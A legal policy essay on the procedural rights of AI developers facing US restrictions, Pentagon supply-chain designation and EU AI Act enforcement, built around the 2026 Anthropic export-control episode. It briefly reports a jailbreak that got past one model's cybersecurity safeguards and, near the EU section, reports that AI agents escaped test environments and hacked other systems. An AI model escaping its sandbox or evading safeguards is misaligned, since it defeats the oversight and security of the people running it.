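While those bills wait in Congress, the US government is already restricting AI models, mostly without hearings. In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to switch off its two newest models worldwide. Anthropic negotiated an end to the restriction in 18 days, without a hearing. The same month, OpenAI held back a new model because officials asked it to. The Defense Department has also excluded Anthropic from its supply chain, and that is the only one of these actions courts have ruled on. In the EU, the European Commission must hear a developer before fining it, but the Commission both investigates and decides the case.

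### The June letter

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for defending computer systems. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives this account.

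At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on it needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts Anthropic's time to comply at roughly 90 minutes.

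The order was an "is-informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, uses these letters to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. BIS has often sent them to US firms selling chips or chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The bureau had never sent one that covered every foreigner in the world.

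Lutnick gave little explanation. He wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Either a formal hearing or the FRONTIER Act's quick hearing would have entitled Anthropic to more than this.

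The administration and Anthropic disagree about whether the company had any warning. The administration says Amazon had raised concerns and Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic says it had worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release. On June 18 four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick when his department first raised the problem and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix it, in the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Two of them, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later.

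They also disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. In the one case where Fable 5 had written code to exploit a flaw, every model tested could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the government had relied on its own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). No neutral official had the job of comparing that evaluation with Anthropic's tests, though one could have done it, probably on paper and in a few days.

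### How the controls ended

Anthropic's staff met officials at the Commerce Department on the Monday after the order, and Lutnick held regular calls with the company. On June 26 he let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was back online the next day.

In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

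Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that Lutnick's letter contains no criteria for doing so and guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm represented Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada that had sued over the June order, so it isn't neutral. Legion argued that the department had exceeded its legal authority. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) explains that Legion dropped the case once it could use the models again, so no court decided whether the order was lawful.

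Speed is a good argument for the government's approach, because a hearing under the FRONTIER Act could take longer than 18 days and one at the nuclear regulator certainly would. But Anthropic was bargaining with the official who was keeping its products offline, and it agreed to terms that cover future models as well as the jailbreak. A judge asked only whether the June 12 order was justified could not have imposed those terms.

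### Formal hearings for fines, almost nothing for restrictions

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 contains both extremes of agency procedure, and its penalties fall at the formal end. The Secretary of Commerce may fine a violator up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, revoke its licence, or ban it from exporting controlled items. The U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties* expressly requires the Secretary to first give notice and an opportunity for a hearing "on the record in accordance with sections 554 through 557 of title 5", which are the APA's formal hearing provisions.

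Congress then exempted nearly everything else in the export-control statute from the APA. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4821. Administrative procedure*, the APA's sections on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review don't apply. Neither do sections 555 and 558, which normally protect people even in informal cases, so BIS doesn't have to briefly explain why it refused a company's request or let the company correct a problem before losing a licence.

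| | Penalty for breaking an export control | Order that a company now needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Notice beforehand | Required | Not required |
| Hearing | Formal, before any penalty | Informal, after the order, and only if the Under Secretary agrees |
| Who presides | Usually an ALJ | The Under Secretary or an official the Under Secretary picks |
| Basis of the decision | The hearing record | Any information the Under Secretary chooses to consider |

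The right-hand column comes from BIS's own appeal rules, *Appeals and Judicial Review*. Anyone directly harmed by an action can appeal to the Under Secretary within 45 days, and is-informed letters aren't on the list of exceptions. The rules seem broad enough to let a customer such as Legion appeal too. But the order stays in force unless the Under Secretary suspends it, and there is no firm deadline for a decision. In this case the Under Secretary, Kessler, would have been reviewing a letter signed by his own boss. These drawbacks probably explain why Anthropic preferred to talk to Lutnick.

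So Anthropic would have had far better procedural rights if it had ignored the letter and waited for a fine. But it would have risked criminal charges for a wilful violation, which carries up to 20 years in prison for an individual. The other route, applying for licences through BIS's online portal, made little sense for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

A company can still go to court to argue that an order violates the Constitution or goes beyond the statute. The statutory argument is hard to win. In *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit allowed a Chinese textile company to argue that an export restriction went beyond the statute, but required it to show an extreme error and refused to block the restriction. A company challenging an order also wouldn't get a jury, because the order isn't a fine.

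Anthropic might have had a better case than most. Its customers use the models over the internet without receiving a copy, and BIS had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that a bill pending in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests BIS doesn't have that power yet. But the firm thinks the government had some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, given what the models can do.

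Kessler said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and didn't need to. The State, Defense and Energy Departments do review applications for export licences. So an application to export a single product can get more scrutiny within the government than a decision to require licences worldwide.

None of this shows an agency drifting away from formal hearings. In 2018, Congress required formal hearings for penalties but not for restrictions. The nuclear regulator's rules and the FRONTIER Act also require more procedure for fines than for other decisions. The Commerce Secretary, who would run the FRONTIER Act's hearings, already has the power to appoint administrative law judges for export cases.

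### Requests, a framework and an accord

On June 26, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 model but gave access only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had asked for this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" and wrote that the process wasn't quite what OpenAI considered optimal. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Because officials had made a request rather than issued an order, OpenAI had no decision to appeal, and a court probably had nothing to review.

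The request came while the administration was trying to make such reviews routine. An executive order of June 2 told agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it doesn't authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it.

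Kahn (2026), in *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, a column in Fortune, argued four days after the June letter that the country now had a licensing regime for advanced AI and didn't want to admit it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, agrees and calls the framework voluntary "in name only". It worries that a president could secretly give early access to a friendly political party or hold back a competitor's model, though it doesn't claim that either has happened, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from an AI policy group, says the administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria".

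The government argues that dangerous capabilities appear suddenly and officials need to act quickly. Kessler told the House committee that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security", though he expected more rules on model releases. When a member asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. In this candid defence of the policy, he largely conceded the critics' point.

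The critics are right about the pressure, but a true licensing system would be better for developers in one respect, because an agency normally has to explain a licence refusal and defend it in court. OpenAI had neither protection. In the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), sent on August 3, five Democratic senators asked the administration what chance companies get to see the evidence, rebut it, and appeal, and requested an answer within 30 days. If the framework does give companies these chances, the public can't see how.

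On September 29, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The commitments have no legal force, so companies can't be fined for breaking them and the Accord creates no cases to hear. But the government can attach consequences to such promises, as it did in Lutnick's June 30 letter, which made Anthropic's commitments a condition of keeping its models on sale.

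### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The Defense Department acted against Anthropic under a statute that gives companies some procedure. Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" within three days, and it refused. On March 3 he formally found that Claude posed a supply-chain risk, a category meant for suppliers that could compromise government systems. Anthropic learned of the finding by email the next day. On March 6 the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. These dates come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that summarises the court's opinion.

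Hegseth relied on two statutes. Under the first, section 4713 of title 41, an agency must normally notify the supplier, share as much of its reasoning as national security allows, and give the supplier 30 days to respond in writing. The agency head must also find that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. In an urgent case, the agency can act first and consider the supplier's response afterwards. There is no oral hearing or neutral decision-maker. The second statute, section 3252 of title 10, doesn't even give the supplier a right to respond.

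A company can challenge a section 4713 decision directly in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the notice (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026). Anthropic filed on March 9, arguing that the Pentagon had broken the section's procedural and substantive rules, according to the administrative law blog Notice & Comment. In April the court refused to pause the decision but agreed to move quickly because Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" in the meantime (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026).

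On September 25 the court ruled for the department by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. Anthropic is considering further review, according to Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Although the case was expedited, the ruling came after the 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products, which the case was meant to test, had passed on September 2.

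MLex's *Former US judges say designation of Anthropic as risk goes against law* reports that, before the ruling, a group including 149 former judges told the court the government was misreading the statute. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association, objects that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. The procedural problem is that the case depended partly on a technical question, whether a developer could quietly change how a model behaves in military systems, and the judges had to answer it from the department's file without hearing any witnesses.

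Anthropic challenged the other designation in a California trial court, arguing that the department was punishing it for protected speech. Judge Rita Lin held a hearing on July 30 and ruled for Anthropic on August 28. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that she had earlier temporarily blocked the label and Trump's directive that all federal agencies stop using Claude. Her August ruling is compatible with the D.C. Circuit's because they concern different statutes. The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation it reviewed, so the Pentagon can still remove Claude and bar its contractors from using it on defence work.

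### The European Commission

The European Union has written its procedure into law. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

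Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it an opportunity to be heard before imposing a fine. For other measures, including a recall, the provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the decision. Anthropic had none of these guarantees in June.

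A developer's right to see the Commission's file comes from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, not from the AI Act itself. The Charter also protects confidential information and business secrets, so a developer might not see everything a rival or a security agency had supplied. The Act doesn't guarantee an oral hearing either, and in EU law a right to be heard often means a right to reply in writing. Companies accused of breaking competition law, however, can ask for an oral hearing, run by an officer from outside the investigating department. The AI Act left such details to implementing rules that the Commission itself adopts.

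The Commission's AI Office investigates, and the Commission decides. No independent judge takes part at that stage, so the arrangement has the flaw that Roosevelt's committee criticised in American commissions in 1937. By Asimow's definition, the procedure isn't an evidentiary hearing. The EU's courts partly make up for this. They can cancel, reduce or increase a fine on their own judgment, which gives them more power than an American court has when it reviews a formal hearing.

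No case has yet gone through the whole procedure. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4, 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and testing before a product's release. If the companies take that position, the first dispute may be mainly about what the law covers, which the two sides can argue well in writing.

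### State laws

According to ARI, three US states have laws that require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks: California, New York and Illinois. In California and New York, the state's attorney general has to sue a developer in court to collect a fine, so no agency hearing comes first. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation, and in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York has also given its financial regulator an office to oversee developers. In Illinois, the attorney general is also the most likely enforcer.

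## Are less formal hearings worse, and which safeguards would hold?

Nobody has shown directly that formal hearings produce better decisions than informal ones, because researchers rarely know the right answer in each case. Instead, they have compared how often an agency wins before different judges and how much judges in the same job disagree. These comparisons are little help in judging cross-examination or other trial-like features, but they give some reason to worry about judges whose bosses care about the result. An AI regulator could protect against that influence without slowing its hearings much, but the FRONTIER Act would require very little such protection.

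### How often the SEC wins

In May 2015 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) won 90% of the cases its own administrative law judges (ALJs) decided and 69% of its cases in federal court. Two bills in Congress relied on the report, and Raymond Lucia's lawyers cited it in the Supreme Court. The Journal's updated figures for the five years to September 2015, which the American Bankruptcy Institute summarises, were 86% before ALJs and 70% in federal court.

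Velikonja (2017), in *Are the SEC's Administrative Law Judges Biased?*, compared the SEC's success in court with its success before its own administrative law judges (ALJs), using enforcement actions from fiscal years 2007 to 2015. The study left out follow-up proceedings, which the SEC almost always wins, and cases that ended in a settlement or default. Among the remaining 682 defendants, the SEC won against 88% of those in court and 90% of those before ALJs, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zaring (2018), in *Amicus Brief of David Zaring*, also told the Supreme Court that defendants fared no better in court than before ALJs.

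The gap the Journal found came largely from its method. According to Velikonja's *What is Lucia About?*, the Journal counted ALJs' rulings on written evidence alone but left out the equivalent court rulings, known as summary judgments. The SEC wins 96% of summary judgments, which make up about 70% of the cases judges decide, so leaving them out made its court record look much worse. The SEC also brings nearly all of its contested insider trading cases in court and loses more than 40% of them, which lowers its win rate there.

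One of Velikonja's comparisons does favour the critics. The SEC sometimes drops a case because it expects to lose. When Velikonja counted 48 such withdrawals as defeats, the SEC's success rate was 80% in court and 89% before ALJs, a statistically significant gap. The gap was no longer significant in a model that controlled for the type of case and excluded about 20 unexplained withdrawals.

Even perfectly counted win rates couldn't settle whether the ALJs were fair, because the SEC chose where to bring each case. If it sent its weaker cases to its own judges and still won as often as in court, the in-house hearings favoured it. If it sent its stronger cases, equal win rates would suggest that the hearings favoured defendants. Choi and Pritchard (2017), in *The SEC's Shift to Administrative Proceedings*, concluded from actions against public companies outside finance that the SEC was either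 moving more marginal cases in-house or bringing cases there that it would not previously have brought. Win rates also leave out defendants who settle because they expect to lose. The SEC's enforcement director has said that the agency threatened a defendant with an in-house case and the defendant settled.

All of this evidence concerns formal hearings, so it can't show whether a Type B hearing, which falls outside the Administrative Procedure Act's hearing provisions, would be worse. It does show that win rates can easily mislead, and an AI regulator would have far fewer cases to count. Some complaints about the SEC's hearings don't depend on win rates. Grundfest's *Fair or Foul* (2016) points out that the commissioners reconsider an ALJ's decision from scratch and may increase the penalty, so a defendant who appeals can end up worse off.

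### Differences between judges

The best data on Type B hearings come from the immigration courts, whose judges decide thousands of similar asylum cases. In *U.S. Asylum System* (2008), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined more than 198,000 decisions from 19 courts between 1994 and 2007. GAO adjusted for the applicant's nationality, whether the applicant had a lawyer, and several characteristics of the judge. In 14 of the 19 courts, people who had applied on their own initiative were still at least four times more likely to win before the most generous judge than before the strictest.

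GAO's *Asylum* (2016) found that an average applicant's chance of winning varied by 47 percentage points between judges if the person had applied voluntarily, and by 57 points if the application was a defence against deportation. GAO could not allow for the strength of each claim, because the courts' database doesn't record it. TRAC, a nonprofit research project that publishes immigration court data, addresses this by comparing judges in the same court. The Justice Department says it assigns cases within a court at random, so each judge should receive a similar mix. TRAC found that judges' grant rates in San Francisco ranged from 4.8% to 97.1%.

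These gaps aren't strong evidence against informal hearings, because ALJs don't seem to be much more consistent. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017) estimates that a typical disability claimant's chance of success varied by as much as 46 percentage points depending on which ALJ heard the case. Asylum and disability claims differ a lot, so the comparison is rough, but wide disagreement clearly isn't limited to non-ALJ adjudicators. The Social Security gap narrowed by five percentage points between 2007 and 2015, which officials credited to training and checks on the judges' work. Agencies that want more control over their judges can fairly cite that improvement.

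More control can also change who wins. Between October 2024 and the summer of 2026, 279 immigration judges resigned or lost their jobs, about 38% of those serving at the start, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum* reports that the President has removed judges with high grant rates. Of the 130 judges TRAC followed who stayed on the bench throughout, three-quarters denied a larger share of cases in 2026 than in 2021. The increase averaged 33 percentage points.

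Fear of dismissal is only one possible explanation. The overall grant rate had already fallen from over 50% to 32% under President Biden, and both immigration policy and the mix of applicants have changed since 2021. TRAC's figures can't separate these causes, though some of the 130 judges very likely noticed what happened to their colleagues. The rights to a lawyer and to cross-examine witnesses, which Congress wrote into the immigration statute in 1952, stayed in place throughout. An agency can therefore replace the people who decide cases while its hearings keep their trial-like features.

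*Some Kind of Hearing Officer* (Barnett 2019) gives examples of pressure on judges at other agencies. The director of the patent office could order a new hearing and add judges to the panel until it reached the result the director wanted. A former SEC administrative law judge said the agency had questioned her loyalty because she ruled against it. Her formal status didn't prevent the pressure, though such status makes an agency's threats harder to carry out.

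### Cost and speed

ACUS has noted that some Type B programmes have huge backlogs while others keep up with their work. Informality alone evidently doesn't make an agency fast. The EPA's informal penalty cases took about as long as its formal ones, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing hearings stayed slow after it simplified them.

The number of judges can matter more than the procedure. Immigration judges decided about 8,800 asylum cases a month in late 2025, after the administration fired many of them. By June 2026 it had hired several hundred replacements, and the monthly total passed 14,000.

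Cutting procedure can save time too, but it may change the results. In March 2002 the Justice Department simplified appeals to the Board of Immigration Appeals. Among other things, board members could uphold a decision without writing an opinion, which they did in 44% of asylum appeals. The backlog shrank, but GAO found that the board made fewer than half as many decisions in favour of asylum seekers in the four years after the change as in the four years before. The September 11 attacks, six months before the change, may have made officials stricter. GAO also could not tell whether the additional refusals were mistakes, because it had no data on the merits. Even so, an agency that skips written reasons to save time should not assume that its decisions will stay the same.

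### Does informality suit AI cases?

An AI regulator would have better reasons than most agencies to keep its hearings informal. A developer may replace a model within months, so a two-year case about it could be pointless. Some of the evidence will be dangerous to publish, because an account of how a model helped someone design a pathogen could help someone else do the same. Many disputes will concern general scientific questions, such as whether a certain score on a biology test means a model gives real help to an amateur. A biologist may learn more from reading the data than lawyers would from questioning another biologist. ACUS considers written hearings a good choice when experts disagree about general facts.

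These are good reasons for tight deadlines, closed sessions and written evidence, but they don't justify letting the investigators advise the decider in private or letting the agency's head choose a decider for one case. An agency could adopt the first three practices without the last two, though supporters of informality often treat them all as one package.

The strongest argument against informal hearings is that they are more open to pressure and favouritism. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and all of them have friends and enemies in Washington. Suspending one company's model sends its customers to the others. Immigration judges decide thousands of cases a month, so TRAC can detect changes in their behaviour. A regulator that suspended three models a year could favour one company without it showing up in the statistics. Outsiders could judge its fairness only by reading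 its reasons, so publishing them would matter more for AI than for asylum.

Mistakes in either direction would also be serious. Wrongly suspending a model could cost its developer a lot of money and disrupt hospitals or businesses that rely on it, and wrongly releasing one could kill people. Procedures that only give the developer more chances to win make wrongful suspensions less likely but may make wrongful releases more likely. A closed record and a neutral decider are more useful because they expose weak evidence on either side. Suspending the model before the hearing also helps, since the government can reverse a suspension but not a mass poisoning.

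### An emergency order against the developer

Suppose the Secretary of Commerce issues an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, without warning, against the developer whose "test copy" lacked its biological weapons filter. A court would use the three factors in *Mathews v. Eldridge* to decide how much process the developer was due.

The company's own interest is large but temporary. If it loses a successful model for 45 days, it could lose customers as well as revenue, and section 8 of the bill offers no compensation if the order was a mistake. But a company that can afford to train such a model can wait more easily than George Eldridge could.

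The risk of a mistake depends on what the parties dispute. The managers' honesty about the "test copy" would matter a lot in a case about a fine, but it hardly matters here, because an emergency order can cover a test copy too. The most valuable safeguard would be a few hours to see the evidence and answer it, which Anthropic did not get in June 2026. In this case, the developer might be able to use that time to show that the investigators had tested the wrong version, or that the filter was running on a separate server.

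The government's interest in stopping a real danger of this kind outweighs almost anything in a benefits case, and waiting might give outsiders time to copy or misuse the model. But sharing the evidence on the same day would be little burden on the government.

A court would probably allow the suspension without an earlier hearing, provided that the developer could get one soon afterwards. Going without a hearing would be harder to justify at each 90-day renewal, because the government would have had months to prepare, the emergency would be a weaker reason for skipping one, and the developer's losses would have grown. The bill gives no hearing on renewals, so a due process challenge to the second or third renewal would be much stronger than a challenge to the first order.

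The developer might also object that the Secretary who issued the order would rule on whether it was justified. Barnett notes that the Supreme Court has never applied the *Mathews* factors to the choice of decider. It asks instead whether the decider is actually biased, or whether the risk of bias is too high. In 2016 it held that a judge who had played a significant part in prosecuting a man could not later hear his case. The developer could cite that ruling, but agency heads routinely approve charges and then decide the cases, and in 1955 the Court allowed an officer supervised by enforcement officials to decide a deportation case. Barnett concludes that Congress and the agencies have broad discretion over who hears a case. A developer that wants a neutral decider would have to persuade Congress to require one.

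### Safeguards short of a formal hearing

Type B hearings can have most of the important protections of formal adjudication. ACUS's *Evidentiary Hearings Not Required by the Administrative Procedure Act* (2016) is a list of best practices for them, and Asimow wrote the report behind it. ACUS recommends that agencies adopt rules under which:

- the decision rests only on evidence that all parties could see;
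- outsiders may not discuss the merits privately with the decider, and any message that gets through goes on the record at once;
- staff who investigated or prosecuted the case may not decide it or advise the decider;
- a decider must step aside for a financial interest, personal hostility or having prejudged the facts;
- the decider gives written or recorded reasons, and somebody more senior can review them.

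The list is usefully flexible in technical and secret cases. Staff who took no part in the investigation may privately help the decider understand the evidence, as long as they don't add new facts. An AI regulator's engineers could therefore explain a test result to a hearing officer who was a lawyer. The agency may also limit cross-examination, or hold it in private, when it would endanger national security or when nobody's credibility is in dispute.

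ACUS's 2016 list leaves out minimum qualifications for deciders and protection against dismissal, both of which the immigration courts' experience suggests are important. To address that gap, Barnett proposes that agencies publish standard information about their hearing officers' independence, like the disclosures consumers get about products. The survey behind the proposal asked agencies how they hire these officers, whether they separate them from the investigators, who rates the officers' work, whether officers can earn bonuses, and what it takes to remove them. A developer could then learn before its hearing that, for example, the head of enforcement decides the officer's bonus. Disclosure wouldn't prohibit that arrangement, but it might embarrass the agency into changing it.

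### How the FRONTIER Act compares

| Safeguard | What section 8 provides |
|---|---|
| Closed record | None. The developer sees the information behind the first order, but the Secretary may rely on other material |
| Separation of functions | None |
| Ban on private contacts | None |
| Protected decider | None. The Secretary decides, with or without a hearing officer |
| Stated qualifications | None |
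| Chance to rebut | A hearing, with no rules on witnesses |
| Written reasons | Required for a final order, a renewal or a refusal to lift an order, but not for the hearing decision |
| Publication | Final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions |
| Review by someone more senior | None in the department, because the Secretary decides |

The FRONTIER Act's strongest safeguard is openness. The Secretary would have to send every order and any technical assessment to four congressional committees within three days, and report to them at least twice a year on the outcomes of all hearings. Members of Congress might notice if one company kept getting lighter treatment. The public would know less, because the Secretary wouldn't have to publish provisional orders or refusals to lift an order.

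The bill gives the developer more access to evidence than ACUS's list does. The Secretary must hand over "all information" behind the order, with no exception for classified material, which ACUS would let an agency protect. A Secretary with a secret intelligence report would have to show it to the company or make the case without it. The drafters may not have intended this. A sensible compromise would be to let a neutral officer read the secret material and give the company a summary.

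The missing safeguards would fit within the Secretary's 30 days to decide. Barring investigators from advising the hearing officer and banning private calls would take no time, and a short written decision might take a day or two. The most useful change would be to make the hearing officer mandatory and require that officer to write a recommended decision. The Secretary would still have the final say, but could reject the recommendation only by publishing reasons. ACUS makes a similar suggestion for agencies with a significant number of cases.

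### What a later Secretary could undo

The Secretary could add most of these protections by regulation, without waiting for Congress. Agencies sometimes add procedure voluntarily. In 2016, after the controversy over its win rates, the SEC gave defendants in its own hearings substantially more procedural rights. But the next Secretary could repeal the regulation.

| Where the safeguard comes from | Who could remove it | Earlier example |
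|---|---|---|
| Agency custom or guidance | The agency, at any time | Some agencies' only bans on private contacts |
| Agency regulation | The agency, with a new regulation | The EPA ended its formal hearings on water permits in 2000 |
| Statute | Congress, or a court that finds it unconstitutional | Congress took deportation hearings out of the APA in 1950 |
| Due process clause | No agency or ordinary statute, though courts can read it narrowly | The Supreme Court rejected Carlos Marcello's claim in 1955 |

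The department could repeal its own procedural rules quickly. The FRONTIER Act requires it to follow section 553 of the APA when it makes regulations, but that section exempts rules of agency procedure from public comment. The department would have to follow its rules until the repeal took effect, so a developer whose case was nearly over might still benefit from them. A repeal is most likely when a rule gets in the way of something the department badly wants to do, as the Justice Department's standards for temporary immigration judges did in 2025.

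The statute should therefore require a closed record, separation of functions, a ban on private contacts and a published recommendation. These provisions would take up perhaps a page. The statute should also set qualifications for hearing officers, as the law does for patent judges.

Protection from dismissal is less secure, even when it is written into a statute, because the courts may strike it down. Drafters who want an independent hearing officer could instead require the Secretary of Commerce to borrow one from another agency, as agencies already do with ALJs. The Secretary would then have no control over the officer's pay, promotion or job, whatever the courts decide about dismissal.
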